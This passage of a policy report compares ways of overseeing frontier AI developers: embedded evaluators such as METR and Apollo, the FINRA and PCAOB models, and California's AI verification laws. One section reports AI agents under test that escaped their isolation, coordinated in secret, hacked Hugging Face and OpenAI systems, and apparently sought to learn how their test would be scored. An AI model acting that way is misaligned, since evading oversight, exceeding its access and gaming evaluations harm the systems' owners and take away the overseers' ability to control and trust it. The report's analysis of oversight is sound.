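| Who decides what to publish? | METR, after cuts in categories fixed in advance | Apollo, after cuts to confidential material |
| What follows a bad finding? | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic, which grants access voluntarily | It ends after four months unless OpenAI agrees to more |

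METR's terms are better on scope, access and publication, but on the last two questions the companies keep nearly all the control in both cases. An evaluator that finds a serious danger can warn the public, but it cannot delay a release.

The choice of interviewees can strongly affect whether an evaluator learns of a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a company's 400 researchers know that a safety monitor failed. An evaluator who interviews 30 of the 400 at random has about an 80% chance of meeting at least one of the 20. If the evaluator instead picks 30 at random from a company list of 100 people that includes only one of the 20, the chance falls to 30%. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to hide anything, because managers may suggest the people they consider most helpful.

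OpenAI also limits how Apollo can use interviews. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could not publish that on the engineer's word alone. It would have to confirm it with other evidence or get OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and a careful evaluator would want to confirm such a story anyway. Its weakness is that people often know things nobody wrote down. Interviews are most valuable in those cases, but OpenAI can then keep the substance of the story out of the report.

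Redactions raise a similar problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. If the evidence is removed, readers might dismiss an alarming conclusion as unsupported. Anthropic's fixed categories leave less room for argument about each cut, though much depends on how narrow the categories are. According to a person who spoke to Reuters, evaluators and developers often disagree because the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk.

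Both companies let the evaluator tell readers about the gaps. An evaluator can write that it asked about a certain training run and received no answer, so that readers don't mistake the missing answer for a clean result. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR told readers that, except where it said otherwise, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This statement makes a redacted report much more useful if readers trust METR.

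### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's research systems.

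OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. A week later, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents, in which investigators would read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. Transcripts show what the agents did and how they reasoned, employees can say whether anyone had noticed earlier signs, and training records may explain why the agents behaved that way.

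METR and Redwood Research then examined the incident. In August, METR reported that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the test, rather than stealing the answers. The investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI held, because nobody could have learned the motive from Hugging Face's damaged servers.

OpenAI could have investigated the incident privately and fixed the fault just as well, but its competitors and Congress would have learned much less. Amodei cited the incident as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development, and linked to METR's account of the agents' conduct. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. METR's president also gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate.

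METR called its investigation brief, and an explanation of one incident cannot show how often similar behaviour occurs. METR later asked OpenAI for access to study internal incidents more widely, using Hugging Face as its example, but the November agreement covers only one training run. METR may learn a lot about how reinforcement learning produces misbehaviour, but it will not be able to say whether OpenAI has had other, undisclosed incidents.

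Money was probably not the main obstacle to a wider inquiry. METR listed incident investigations among the projects that its $71 million would fund, so it did not need OpenAI to pay, but it did need OpenAI's permission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators' problem is partly money and that the field needs a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). METR's experience suggests that even a well-funded evaluator needs a right of access.

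### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

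Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this description and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising their contracts. It signed the contracts the following month.

Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. All three have since criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have personal reasons to be critical, but they also know more than almost anyone outside OpenAI about how it works with evaluators. Balesni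 recalled seeing evaluators bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

The dismissals are likely to make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. An engineer who is unsure what the rules allow can avoid trouble by telling an evaluator as little as possible. Anthropic's rule is easier to follow, because staff can share almost anything outside a few named categories. At OpenAI, an employee has to know whether an evaluator's question falls within the agreed scope of a particular project.

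Brundage and colleagues want developers and governments to protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith. Employees who answer an auditor's questions need similar protection. A developer could provide some of it by stating, in the evaluator's contract and its own employment policies, that staff may answer any question within the scope of the assessment and will not be punished for honest answers. It could also name someone outside the employees' chain of command who can quickly decide whether a document is safe to share.

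Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists them among five elements of a possible law on frontier AI. A law could stop a developer from sending its evaluators away after a critical report, and could give METR the kind of access to OpenAI that it has so far had to negotiate. But the law would do little about lenient evaluators if developers could still choose who evaluates them.

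## Regulators run and funded by an industry

Developers that choose their own evaluators can avoid strict ones. One remedy is a single body, funded by the industry's companies, that writes and enforces rules for all of them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbrokers, under a government agency that can overrule it. FINRA has barred dishonest brokers but has rarely punished investment bankers. In 2026 AI executives and US officials discussed a similar body for frontier AI. By December the plan no longer included a government supervisor, so the proposed body more closely resembled Britain's discredited press watchdog than FINRA.

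### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private organisation, but firms that trade shares and bonds for customers have to join it. Their employees who do this work must register too, and the industry funds it (Tuch, 2015, *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*). FINRA took over in 2007 from an association that dated from 1939, when the theory was that brokers could police one another's ethics better than the government could.

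The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA drafts its own rules, but most need the SEC's approval before they take effect. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Once in force, the rules bind members like law. Some are very detailed, but the most important one simply requires "high standards of commercial honor" and fair dealing.

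FINRA's staff examine firms regularly and can demand documents and testimony. Suppose an examiner finds that a broker has been making needless trades with a retired customer's savings to earn commissions. FINRA can offer the broker a settlement or bring charges before a hearing panel, which usually includes people from the industry. The panel can fine the broker, suspend them or bar them for life, and it can expel a firm. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records.

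The industry as a whole has considerable influence over FINRA, since it funds the regulator and holds 10 of the 22 board seats. But a single firm cannot choose its examiner, limit what the examiner reads or, unless it leaves the business, resign to avoid a fine. An AI developer today can do all three with its outside evaluators.

### The disciplinary record

Tuch collected every FINRA disciplinary matter from January 2008 to June 2013 to see how often FINRA punished investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers, restructurings and sales of shares or bonds. They seldom handle an ordinary customer's money, but FINRA's rules apply to them. FINRA imposed sanctions in 4,116 cases during that period, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Untouchables of Self-Regulation*, and Tuch found that remarkably few involved investment bankers.

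The low count may not mean that investment bankers behaved well, since Delaware judges, who hear many disputes over American mergers, had repeatedly criticised them by then. In 2011 one judge found that bankers had "secretly and selfishly" manipulated the sale of a company to earn fees for their firm. When Tuch looked up the records of bankers whom Delaware judges had criticised, none had a disciplinary action against them.

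This is good evidence that FINRA missed or ignored some serious misconduct. It does not show how common the misconduct was, because a few prominent lawsuits are not a representative sample and a judge's criticism does not establish that a banker broke a FINRA rule. The study also does not show that a government agency would have done better. In a published reply, Morrison and Wilhelm (2015) called Tuch's conclusions contestable but had some sympathy for the proposal to teach bankers ethics through professional examinations.

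Tuch considers several explanations, including regulatory capture, a lack of expertise in investment banking and FINRA's stated preference for protecting investors. The last fits Tierney's finding, in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (2024), that FINRA has reserved its harshest penalty mainly for open dishonesty and harm to investors. An AI regulator with the same habits might punish small developers for clear breaches without challenging the hardest judgements made by the largest laboratories.

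Critics also complain that FINRA is too lenient with large brokerages. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said some find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly. Suppose a firm saves $10 million a year by neglecting compliance and FINRA catches it once every five years. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to outweigh the saving.

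FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. It gained the authority to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but gave no firm the label in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it may have set a low bar, but very likely at least one firm deserved the label.

The pattern resembles the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, in which an industry's own regulator investigates less often than customers would like. But government supervision can also fail. Irwin (2012) reports in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* that neither the SEC nor FINRA acted against Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud until he confessed in 2008.

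Tuch still wants to keep self-regulation and improve it. Private lawsuits and SEC enforcement probably cannot make up for FINRA's weakness, and an industry body can write more detailed rules about professional conduct than a court or agency could.

### The case for an industry body

Defenders of the FINRA model argue that an industry has the experts a regulator needs and can afford to pay them. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A regulator with 200 of them would need about $200 million a year for their pay alone. Frontier developers could easily cover this, but Congress is very unlikely to approve such salaries for civil servants. Kahn expects the White House to like that developers would pay instead of taxpayers.

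An industry body can also write rules faster, because its staff already understand the technology and it avoids some of the procedures that slow federal agencies. Congress has used similar bodies to oversee futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas says Congress has repeatedly given industry bodies this kind of money, hiring rules and speed but has never given them to a government agency, though in theory it could.

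Thomas qualifies the argument about speed by noting that an industry able to write rules quickly may not want to. Left alone, its best strategy is to write one set that satisfies the law and then stop. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the industry's response is inadequate.

Thomas also argues that an industry body could be more independent of politicians than a federal agency. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private organisation. This protection is useful but incomplete, because the president would still control the agency that approves the organisation's rules and budget.

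### Britain's press watchdog

British newspapers tried self-regulation without compulsory membership or a public supervisor. They set up the Press Complaints Commission in 1991, after an official inquiry warned that Parliament might legislate if the press did not control itself. Publishers paid for the Commission through a levy, the industry's funding body chose its chair, and a committee of editors wrote its code of practice. The Commission could make a newspaper print a critical ruling, but it could not impose fines or compel anyone to hand over documents. Publishers could also leave, as the owner of the Daily Express did in January 2011.

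The phone-hacking scandal exposed these weaknesses. Journalists at the News of the World had illegally listened to people's voicemail messages. After one of the newspaper's reporters went to prison in 2007, the Commission questioned the newspaper but not the editor in charge at the time of the hacking, because he had resigned. In 2009 the Guardian reported that hacking was far more widespread. The Commission looked into it again and published a report that said it had found no new evidence that others were involved and criticised the Guardian's coverage. It withdrew the report in July 2011, when the scale of the hacking became undeniable.

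The government then asked a judge, Sir Brian Leveson, to investigate the press. His report of November 2012 concluded that the Commission had never really been a regulator. It handled complaints, but it lacked the powers to investigate or punish serious misconduct, and it depended too heavily on the industry that paid for it. Having 10 of its 17 members from outside the press did not solve the problem. Leveson recommended a new self-regulator with the power to impose fines, and a separate public body to check that the self-regulator met minimum standards of independence.

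Most large publishers instead created the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014. IPSO can investigate serious failings and fine a publisher up to £1 million, and its members sign contracts that bind them to its rulings. But the industry still pays for it, editors still dominate the committee that writes the code, and membership is still voluntary. The Guardian and the Financial Times never joined. IPSO fined nobody in its first decade, and it has declined the checks that Leveson recommended.

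Parliament had tried to make those checks attractive. Under a law it passed in 2013, newspapers outside an approved regulator could have been made to pay both sides' costs in many lawsuits, even if they won. Ministers never brought that part of the law into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024, so publishers lost little by refusing. The nuclear operators' institute is also a private body, but its members know that an insurer and a government regulator may act if they ignore it.

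### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the body on FINRA. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of its money. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let others download and modify their models. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would form a majority and that he hoped the body would be running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

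The body would first decide which models count as frontier models, using their scores on a regularly updated set of tests. It would then examine those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It could also check whether a model tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Developers of weaker models would be exempt.

Developers would share each frontier model for review "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, this sets a maximum, so a developer could comply by sharing a model three days before release. Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days, a much stronger requirement. Either way, the review would come too late to cover internal use. Hassabis does suggest the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the risks became serious enough.

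The standards body would initially develop the tests in consultation with the laboratories. This is practical because the laboratories know the most about testing frontier models. But a laboratory that knows the questions can train its model to pass them without making the model safer. Hassabis therefore wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret.

Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. A developer that disliked the results could argue that the tests needed more work, and this might be true for years because the science of testing AI is immature. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but has called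 for a clear and precise plan to make the system mandatory and for independent audits of whether companies comply.

### Rival designs

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published proposals within about five weeks of Hassabis's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares all three. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the agency's first day to block a release. Altman preferred an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. It could pressure those that refused to comply by limiting their access to frontier models and markets.

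Amodei's version is the simplest to enforce but the most vulnerable to an agency that lacks expertise or takes orders from a hostile president. Anthropic's later draft federal bill is much more cautious. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

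Two other designs try to fix weaknesses in the FINRA model. Thomas's, published in Lawfare, keeps a single industry body but gives it more enforcement power. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, splits the work among several organisations. It compares industry funding for evaluators to issuers paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

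| | Hassabis | Thomas | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly industry | Providers of computing power, through a levy | Non-industry sources for the standards; industry for shared testing tools |
| Who writes the standards? | The standards body, consulting developers on tests at first | The industry body's technical staff, with help from developers' employees | A body that takes no money from AI companies |
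| Who tests the models? | The standards body, with government laboratories and outside auditors | The industry body | Public-interest institutions |
| Which models? | Frontier models, before release | Members' models, including those they use only internally | Frontier models, including internal ones |

Thomas's levy would make it harder for one developer to threaten the regulator's budget. But some of the largest providers of computing power, such as Google, also build frontier models or own shares in companies that do, so some of the money would still come from companies the regulator oversees.

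Nguyen and colleagues deal with this more directly by keeping industry money away from the people who define "safe". They would also combine funding and access in multi-year agreements, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either after a critical report. The drawback is that somebody else has to pay for the standards. Government is the obvious source, but Thomas prefers industry money because Congress's budgets are unstable. Writing standards is much cheaper than testing models, however, so a foundation or a modest public grant might be enough.

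Both designs also account for problems FINRA never faced. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They would set rules in advance for which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify. They also want the body to certify how a company tests and monitors its models, rather than each version.

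### From federal plan to private body

The idea initially had support within the US government. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it in July. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. The Chinese financial journalist 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

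OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

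The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. As of September, its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. They were considering Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a scientific adviser, though they had not approached everyone on their list. Her expertise would be valuable, but METR would have a conflict of interest if its founder advised the body that certified METR and its competitors.

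The companies say they are copying FINRA, but their plan lacks its most important features. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the proposed body's enforcement powers are still undefined. Without a law, no developer has to join, and a member can leave if it dislikes a ruling. Antitrust law may also limit how far competitors can punish one another. In these respects the plan resembles the Press Complaints Commission. The new body could still be useful, because common test methods and incident reports would make developers easier to compare, and Congress could later give it legal powers.

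By early December 2026 there was no sign that the body had launched, and the federally supervised version Hassabis wanted did not exist. Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work in August and become chair of Google DeepMind, which gave him more time for policy. On 4 December he backed voluntary principles that King Charles presented to technology executives in London, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the principles, developers and users of AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the principles are not meant as the basis for regulation.

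### Rules that shut out rivals

An industry that writes its own rules may make them too weak, but it may also make them too expensive for newcomers to follow. Suppose a rule requires every frontier developer to spend $20 million a year on testing and paperwork. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The large company might support the rule even if it did nothing for safety, because it would gain more from losing a competitor than it spent on compliance.

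Both problems can occur together, as when a rule requires a large compliance department but still lets a company release almost any model it likes. AI Central reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the leading laboratories' safety campaign as an attempt to build a "moat" of compliance costs around their business. The laboratories' support for regulation is weak evidence of this, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology would support regulation too. Better evidence would come from the rules themselves, such as a costly requirement that rarely finds a dangerous model.

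The new standards authority has already raised this concern. 李 reports that its planners did not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though its standards could apply to them later. Those developers might then have to follow rules that three competitors wrote without them.

The make-up of the board can reduce the risk. Thomas would have all member developers elect the industry's representatives, so that the largest companies do not each get a permanent seat. Start-ups that build frontier models would be members and could vote. The supervising agency would decide which companies have to join, because existing members would be tempted to write the membership rule to suit themselves. Thomas would at first require any company that has a model trained with at least 10^26 calculations to join, and later replace that threshold with a test of what models can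 do. The threshold is easy to apply, but it could miss a developer that built a dangerous model with fewer calculations.

Representatives of small developers would probably resist unnecessary costs, but they might join the large developers in opposing strict safety rules. The board therefore also needs members with no stake in the industry. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas proposes a similar margin. If all 10 of FINRA's industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to join them to win.

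Those public governors may also become more sympathetic to the industry over time. Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition drift" on FINRA's board, where changes in the public representatives' conflicts of interest can shift the board's priorities. Thomas's method for choosing independent governors might make this worse. To ensure that companies respect the governors, each candidate would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones, which would let the industry block anyone it expected to be too strict. Requiring approval from the independent governors and the supervising agency would be safer, and the industry could still comment on each candidate.

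## Private auditors licensed and inspected by government

American accountants used to supervise their own audits of public companies, through a board they paid for. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress gave the job to a new board that can inspect private auditors and punish them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but audits seem to have improved where the new board can inspect them. California and Connecticut have since passed laws to approve private verifiers for AI, and a stricter bill is before Congress. California's law provides for licensing verifiers, as in accounting, but not for inspecting them.

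### How accountants reviewed one another

In 1977, under pressure from Congress, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) began a peer review programme. Every three years, a firm that audited public companies hired another accounting firm to examine its methods and a sample of its audits. The profession also created a Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of distinguished outsiders, to oversee the reviews. The accounting firms paid for the Board, which had no power to discipline them.

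Peer review may have helped small firms improve their procedures, but in 25 years no reviewer failed any of the largest firms. Those firms reviewed one another, so a firm that gave a harsh review could expect one in return.

The Board's weakness became obvious in 2000. An investigation ordered by the SEC had found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, mostly by partners and staff who held investments in companies the firm audited. The SEC asked the Board to check whether other large firms had the same problem, but the AICPA section that funded the Board refused to pay for those reviews.

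In January 2002 the Board voted to disband. In a statement quoted by the CFA Institute, it mentioned the funding cut-off, the stalled reviews and slow negotiations over a new charter. But it finally voted to disband because the SEC, without consulting it, had been designing a new system in private talks with the AICPA and the five largest firms, which controlled the Board's money.

### What Enron exposed

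Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships run by its own finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it corrected its accounts going back to 1997, removing nearly $600 million of reported profit, and the next month it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the original accounts.

Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen took him off its Enron work after Enron complained about him, so Enron was influencing who checked its accounts even inside the audit firm.

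Peer review gave no warning of this. About a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, conducted by Deloitte. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had stopped auditing.

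Andersen held state licences to practise throughout. The states could have revoked them at any time, but nobody outside the profession regularly checked the firm's audits, so the states had little reason to act until the damage was public.

### What the 2002 law changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after an even larger accounting fraud came to light at WorldCom, another Andersen client. The law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants. Public companies and brokerages fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees (Bramwell 2025, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*), so the audit firms can no longer cut off their overseer's funding.

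A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, inspects firms' work, and can fine a firm or bar it from the market. The law also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required firms to change the partner in charge of a company's audit every five years.

Congress left one conflict of interest largely in place, because the audited company still pays the auditor. A committee of the company's independent directors now hires the auditor, instead of the managers who prepared the accounts. This is an improvement, since those directors have less to hide, but they still serve the company's shareholders, who may not welcome bad news. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, such an auditor would score only 2 out of 3.

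### How an inspection works

The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, mostly difficult ones plus some at random. They read the working papers and question the audit team.

Suppose a company reported that its customers owed it $500 million. The inspectors would check whether the auditor had contacted some of those customers or had just accepted a manager's list. If it had accepted the list, they would record a deficiency even if every customer owed the money, because the auditor had no good reason to believe it. This lets the PCAOB catch careless work before it leads to a scandal.

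The PCAOB publishes the audit deficiencies it finds without naming the companies audited. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's internal quality control only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year. Firms therefore have a reason to cooperate before anyone threatens their registration.

In 2024, inspectors judged that auditors still lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits examined, down from 46% in 2023. The typical audit is better than these figures suggest, because inspectors look for hard cases, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

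Audit firms can also corrupt inspections. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees. They used the lists to improve their paperwork before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The episode suggests that firms take inspections seriously, but also that inspections are vulnerable when inspectors hope to work for the firms they inspect. AI oversight is likely to have the same weakness, because few people have the skills to audit AI companies or inspect their auditors.

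### Auditors the board could not inspect

Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, wherever that auditor works. For years, however, China and several European countries refused to let American inspectors in, so the PCAOB could not inspect some registered auditors even though they followed the same American rules as the others.

Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, before and after inspections began. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect became more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in these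 ways before the inspections.

Countries that turned inspectors away may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the extra warnings could partly reflect excessive caution. But caution alone would not explain the cleaner profit figures, and other explanations are less likely because there was no earlier gap. The study is fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection improves an auditor's work even when the client keeps paying for it. The Gujarat trial could not show this because it changed who paid as well as repeating some of the readings.

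### The board's position in 2026

The PCAOB was nearly abolished in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have ended its fees and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian found in June that the provision broke the rules for budget bills, and it did not become law. In July, the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the SEC chairman's request, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025).

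The PCAOB began 2026 with its legal powers intact but less money. In January the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, as Slack-Jorgensen (2026) reports in *SEC Cuts PCAOB Funding by 9.4%*. The SEC also installed a new chair and new members, and cut the chair's pay by 52% and the members' by 42%, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Critics had complained for years that the PCAOB paid far more than federal agencies do.

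Compulsory fees let this kind of body pay high salaries, which is one of its main attractions for AI, but they do not protect it from the agency that approves its budget. The SEC, which approves the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), can also dismiss the board's members at will, because the Supreme Court struck down their protection from removal in 2010.

### From accounting to AI

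The main proposal for applying this model to AI is for government to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet a safety standard. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an early version called "regulatory markets" in 2023. In that version, government would set the outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them, but could choose which.

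For example, a government might decide that a model must not noticeably raise an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon. One private regulator might test this by giving volunteers access to the model, while another might examine its filters and training data. If the second method were cheaper and equally reliable, developers would switch to it without waiting for the legislature to change a rule. Supporters think this would keep standards up to date, since the regulators would profit from better methods and employ people who understand the technology.

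Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a version in which certification is voluntary. A developer that passes gets a seal of approval, and a state may add some protection from lawsuits. A verifier loses its licence if it stops being independent of industry.

The change from compulsory to voluntary oversight is large, because a developer with a dangerous model could decline to apply and give up only the seal and the legal protection. Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, identifies another difference. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, but Fathom's verifiers can only withhold certification, and may lose a customer by doing so.

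Fathom has since partly returned to its earlier position. In June 2026 it argued that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. This matters because competition between verifiers was the original reason to prefer them to a government agency.

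### California

An early version of California's SB 813 was close to Fathom's model. It would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person produced evidence to overturn that assumption.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending them. No developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

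In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that a developer was audited to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, whether or not the developer passed. The developer could cite the audit as a sign of care, while an injured person could point to any warnings in it that the developer ignored. This is fairer to victims than the earlier presumption, but it gives developers a weaker reason to volunteer for audits.

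SB 813 does not require the agency to inspect verifiers' work. Each verifier must send the state a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance changes. The agency must also consider poor record-keeping, conflicts of interest and other failings when it writes suspension rules. But a yearly summary of methods would not reveal that a verifier had skipped the hardest tests. The agency could add inspections through its own procedures, and the PCAOB's experience suggests it should.

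A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit in California must register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own past work or take on an audit if a financial interest would likely affect their judgement, and they must keep their records for ten years. These records would make later inspections possible. The public will be able to report misconduct to the state.

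The register covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover an evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities that no state law addresses.

On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. It must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked four experts, including Hadfield, to advise on stronger laws.

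Their November report proposes making the voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set minimum safety standards, and developers would need independent verification during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

To address the conflict of interest that SB 813 leaves in place, the report also recommends that California consider having the state assign verifiers to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, had told a state senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will be invited back. State assignment would relieve much of that pressure.

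A less convincing recommendation is to fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees developers pay their auditors. The surcharge would widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a quick one. A levy on developers' revenue could raise the same money without this effect.

None of these recommendations is law. California's legislators were due to return on 7 December 2026, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign any bill they pass.

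### Connecticut and Congress

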